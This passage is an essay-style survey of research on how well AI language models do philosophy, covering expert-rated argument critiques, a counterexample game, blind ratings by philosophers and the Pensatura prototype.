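The inference from continuity assumes that AI systems are already good at science, and in mathematics at least, they now clearly are. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contain 337 results on open problems, and that the company says the average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz complained that the writing was too bad to read without AI help, but thought people could learn a lot from it.

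Measuring how good these systems are at philosophy is much harder, because nobody has a list of correct answers to mark them against. Researchers have instead compared the systems' judgments of arguments with those of people who know philosophy, or asked such people to judge what the systems write.

### Marking critiques of arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people can often agree about how good an argument is even if they disagree about its conclusion. For example, philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. But they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian has said she is discussing only finite cases.

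The researchers collected 442 short texts that argue for a position, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. They collected or wrote critiques of these texts, using language models to write about half of the critiques. Human experts then rated 951 critiques from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the attacked point is and how successful the attack is, and gave each critique an overall mark. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some. Language models rated the same critiques, and the researchers measured how far the models' ratings differed from Cooper's. The test therefore measures only whether a model can recognise a good objection, without testing whether it can think of one.

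One of the texts tries to show that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Three experts gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. The same experts all gave this one at least 0.95. Someone could still reply that "everything she believes is true" doesn't look like a moral claim, so even these high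 marks show only that three people found the critique convincing.

The researchers score a model by checking whether it ranks each pair of critiques of the same text in the same order as the expert. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two marks. If it gives both critiques the same mark, the penalty is half that difference. They average the penalties over the pairs for each text, and then over all the texts.

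Suppose the expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The model has only the first two in the wrong order, so its error is

(0.4 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13.

A model that marked these three critiques at random would have an average error of about 0.27. The researchers weight mistakes this way because the order of two critiques hardly matters if the expert thinks they are about equally good.

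| Judge | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| o3 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random marks | 0.173 |

Random marks should incur about half the largest possible penalty, so GPT-5 incurred a little under a quarter of it. The margin of error is about 0.02 for each model, so we can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5 is really better than Claude Opus 4.1. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The model that produced OpenAI's mathematical results is newer and might do considerably better.

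Models were less good at giving the right mark than at putting critiques in order. When the researchers measured the squared difference between the model's overall mark and the expert's, only a few of the best models did better than a judge who gives every critique the average mark of a little over 0.3. (This measure favours cautious marks near the middle of the scale, so it probably makes the models look worse than they are.)

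Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques, so the models can be compared with a human expert. On a second measure, which also takes account of the separate qualities, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the top models are beginning to get close to experts. But they warn that a model could get many pairs right just by recognising the researchers' style, because the critiques that models wrote were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote were almost always strong.

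The human ratings were fairly consistent. Four people rated the same 52 critiques, two others rated some of them, and the raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Most of the large differences came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and the raters resolved all but three. This supports the assumption that people can agree about arguments without agreeing about conclusions. But raters who discuss their work may also come to share mistakes, and the test would then penalise a model for being right. This concern is worth taking seriously because, in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments on the trolley problem, irrelevant factors influenced philosophers at least as much as other academics.

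### Does training in mathematics carry over?

The models that did best at marking critiques were generally those that do best at other tasks. Within each company, newer models tended to beat older ones, and larger models beat smaller ones. We would expect this pattern if philosophers and scientists use the same methods, but also if philosophy mainly requires skill with language, because stronger models are better at both science and language. A general ranking can't separate the contribution of scientific skill from that of other abilities that improve along with it.

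Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the result. If the methods that work there are general, the mode should help with philosophy too.

Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. The thinking version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and most differences were small compared with the margin of error. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with thinking, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that training on mathematics and code doesn't generalize to questions of this kind.

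If they are right, this counts against the step from narrow questions to general ones, where the inference from continuity already looked weak. However, the comparison doesn't quite test their guess. In several of the pairs, the same model answered with its thinking mode on and then off, so it had the same training both times. Writing out more reasoning didn't help much, but the training could still have improved the answers in both modes. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons before it answers, had a much lower error than GPT-4.1, which doesn't, although the two may also differ in other ways.

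Another possibility is that the models stop thinking too early. Claude Opus 4 reached its verdict on the first critique about Aunt Dahlia very quickly, which the researchers call a typical failure. They found that models reasoned more thoroughly, and avoided some of these failures, when the instructions included worked examples. They didn't compare philosophy with scientific questions that are equally hard to check, so we can't tell whether the difficulty is specific to philosophy.

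### The counterexample game

Gettier had to think of his objection as well as recognise that it was a good one. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tests whether language models can find counterexamples to a definition and then repair it. One copy of a model describes a situation that the definition gets wrong. Another copy revises the definition to handle that situation, and the process repeats. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game, lying and forgiving.

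He defined a game, for instance, as an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a professional poker player who is under stress and doesn't enjoy playing, though poker is still a game. All five human judges (Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted it. A later counterexample described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five judges rejected it because they didn't think this was a game. Claude Opus 4.5, which also served as a judge, accepted it and pointed out that psychologists and ordinary speakers call make-believe a game.

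The four humans may have been wrong about this. Wittgenstein used games as his example of a concept whose instances need not have any one feature in common, and many people would say that the children are playing a game. Still, the model was much more lenient overall. Other copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had written 60 counterexamples, of which the model accepted 60 per cent and the humans accepted 32 per cent on average. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human and the model disagreed, the human rejected the counterexample and the model accepted it.

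The humans often disagreed with one another too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57 to 78 per cent of the counterexamples, and the model agreed with the majority on 68 per cent. So the model's verdicts are some evidence of which counterexamples are good, but it probably accepts too many. That matters because Drucker and Mahowald relied on it to judge the thousands of cases that people didn't have time to read.

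In the longest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took randomly assigned turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. According to the model judge, the definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The definitions increasingly turned into lists of special cases. Whether the models could see the earlier rounds made little difference.

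When Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself, the judge accepted 69 per cent of its first counterexamples but at most 30 per cent from the sixth onwards. Some of this fall is no cause for concern, because good counterexamples should become harder to find as a definition improves. But the definitions' accuracy levelled off in the longer runs, where the models continued to revise them in response to bad objections.

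This happened partly because the model that repaired a definition was instructed to revise it, so it couldn't answer that a counterexample was mistaken. A philosopher who defines a neighbour as someone who lives close by can keep her definition when she hears that a family's nearest neighbour lives two miles away. She can reply that two miles is close in the countryside, as the human judges did. A system that could reject bad counterexamples might do much better, provided it judged them more strictly than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

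Drucker and Mahowald contrast the models' lack of progress with philosophers' success in improving their analyses over long periods, but they acknowledge that nobody has asked people to play the game under the same conditions. The contrast may also overstate how well philosophers have done. After Gettier, they too proposed longer and more complicated definitions of knowledge, and they still haven't agreed on one.

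These results matter most to someone who regards conceptual analysis as the core of philosophy. Kornblith doesn't, so he could accept that language models are poor at it without expecting less of them as philosophers.

### Sounding like a philosopher

Other researchers have tested whether AI systems resemble philosophers in their style or opinions. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of research with language models, reports on whether readers could tell philosophical texts by the early model GPT-3 from texts by human philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Experts did better than chance but less well than expected, and other readers did worse still. This shows that a model can imitate a philosopher's style well enough to fool some readers, but not that its arguments are good.

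Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, used a survey in which more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science had responded to 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist" and "Our best physical theories are true or approximately true". They told a language model to impersonate each participant and respond to the same statements. On average, the model's answers were similar to the participants', but they leaned less towards scientific realism (the view that successful theories describe what the world is really like) and were more consistent with one another.

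The similarity is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions described each person's background and beliefs. The consistency, though a virtue in a philosopher, may only mean that the model produced simplified versions of the people it was imitating. For example, a real physicist may believe in electrons but doubt the Big Bang, whereas a stereotypical realist believes in both.

David Freeborn has given several AI models the 2020 PhilPapers survey, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* Such surveys can show which views a model tends to express, which is useful to know if many people ask it for advice. But a model can give the same answer as most philosophers without being able to defend it.

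### When philosophers judge the work

A more direct test is to have philosophers judge writing without telling them who or what produced it. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophy scholars rated writing this way and gave interviews about their attitudes to AI. In the interviews, the scholars moved from resisting AI to accepting it as a tool, and then to a more principled criticism. They recognised its formal competence but denied that it was really doing philosophy, which they thought requires understanding, a body and responsibility for what one says. Yet in the blind ratings they credited the AI's answers with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

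Meng and colleagues conclude that the participants failed to adjust their expectations as the technology improved. Weinberg adds that a cynic might accuse the participants of moving the goalposts. The researchers suggest, more charitably, that the study led the participants to think harder about what philosophy involves.

The interviews and the ratings don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can find an answer original and still deny that the system that produced it understood the question. The blind ratings are better evidence of whether AI systems can produce good philosophical work, because the raters didn't know which texts came from a machine. However, there were only 16 raters, and an original argument can still be a bad one.

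Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that peer-reviewed journals have already published AI-written articles. Acceptance by a journal can be some evidence of quality, since referees look for mistakes. But Daily Nous, the philosophy news site that Weinberg edits, reported in August 2026 that a philosophy journal had published a largely AI-authored article on purpose. That case is weaker evidence of quality because the journal had a reason to publish the article besides its merits. Published articles are also selected from a much larger number of attempts, and Strohmaier says that journals receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

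In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl reports running nearly 12,000 published philosophy papers through an AI-text detector. He set it to wrongly flag 1 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which appeared before ChatGPT. He estimates from the results that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. This includes papers in which AI only polished or translated a person's writing, so we can infer little from the figure about how much of the philosophy came from AI.

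A writing contest organised by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell may provide better evidence. Its purpose is to show other philosophers openly what AI can do. According to its announcement, *AI Philosophy Competition*, each entrant could submit up to three primarily AI-generated essays, with a report on how each was produced. The judges include Chalmers, Cappelen, Dorr and Greco, whose work bears on naturalism. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

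The contest will show what AI systems can produce with some human guidance, not what they produce reliably. Suppose an entrant generates 100 essays and submits the best one. If the other 99 were worthless, she has done a difficult part of the work herself by recognising the good one. The reports should help the judges allow for this. Autonomous AI agents can enter too, but only if a human custodian gives a name and email address. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) says an agent calling itself Clips wrote to him because it was having trouble with this rule.

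### Pensatura

Other people are trying to build systems specifically for philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) presents Pensatura, which Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. They say they have a working prototype that divides a philosophical question into tasks, such as studying sources, developing arguments and looking for objections, and then combines the results into an answer. It stores each argument with its premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so that the premises or that claim can be challenged in later inquiries. For now it deals only with philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority an AI laboratory should give to a system that helped design its own tests.

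Clay says the prototype is more impressive than he imagined in 2019. He reports that it processes about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and expects this to rise to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. These figures measure how much text the system handles, and Clay gives no independent evidence that its philosophy is good. Weinberg, who introduces the article, doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers and worries about what such a system might replace.

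Pensatura can check some of its arguments with Lean, a program that mathematicians use to verify proofs. This gives it a little of the feedback that makes AI systems strong in mathematics. Lean could confirm, for example, that the conclusion about Bertie follows from the two premises about Aunt Dahlia. But it could not establish whether all her beliefs are true, or whether saying that they are is already a moral claim. For questions like these the builders need another standard, and Clay is asking philosophers to help decide when the system's philosophy should count as a success.
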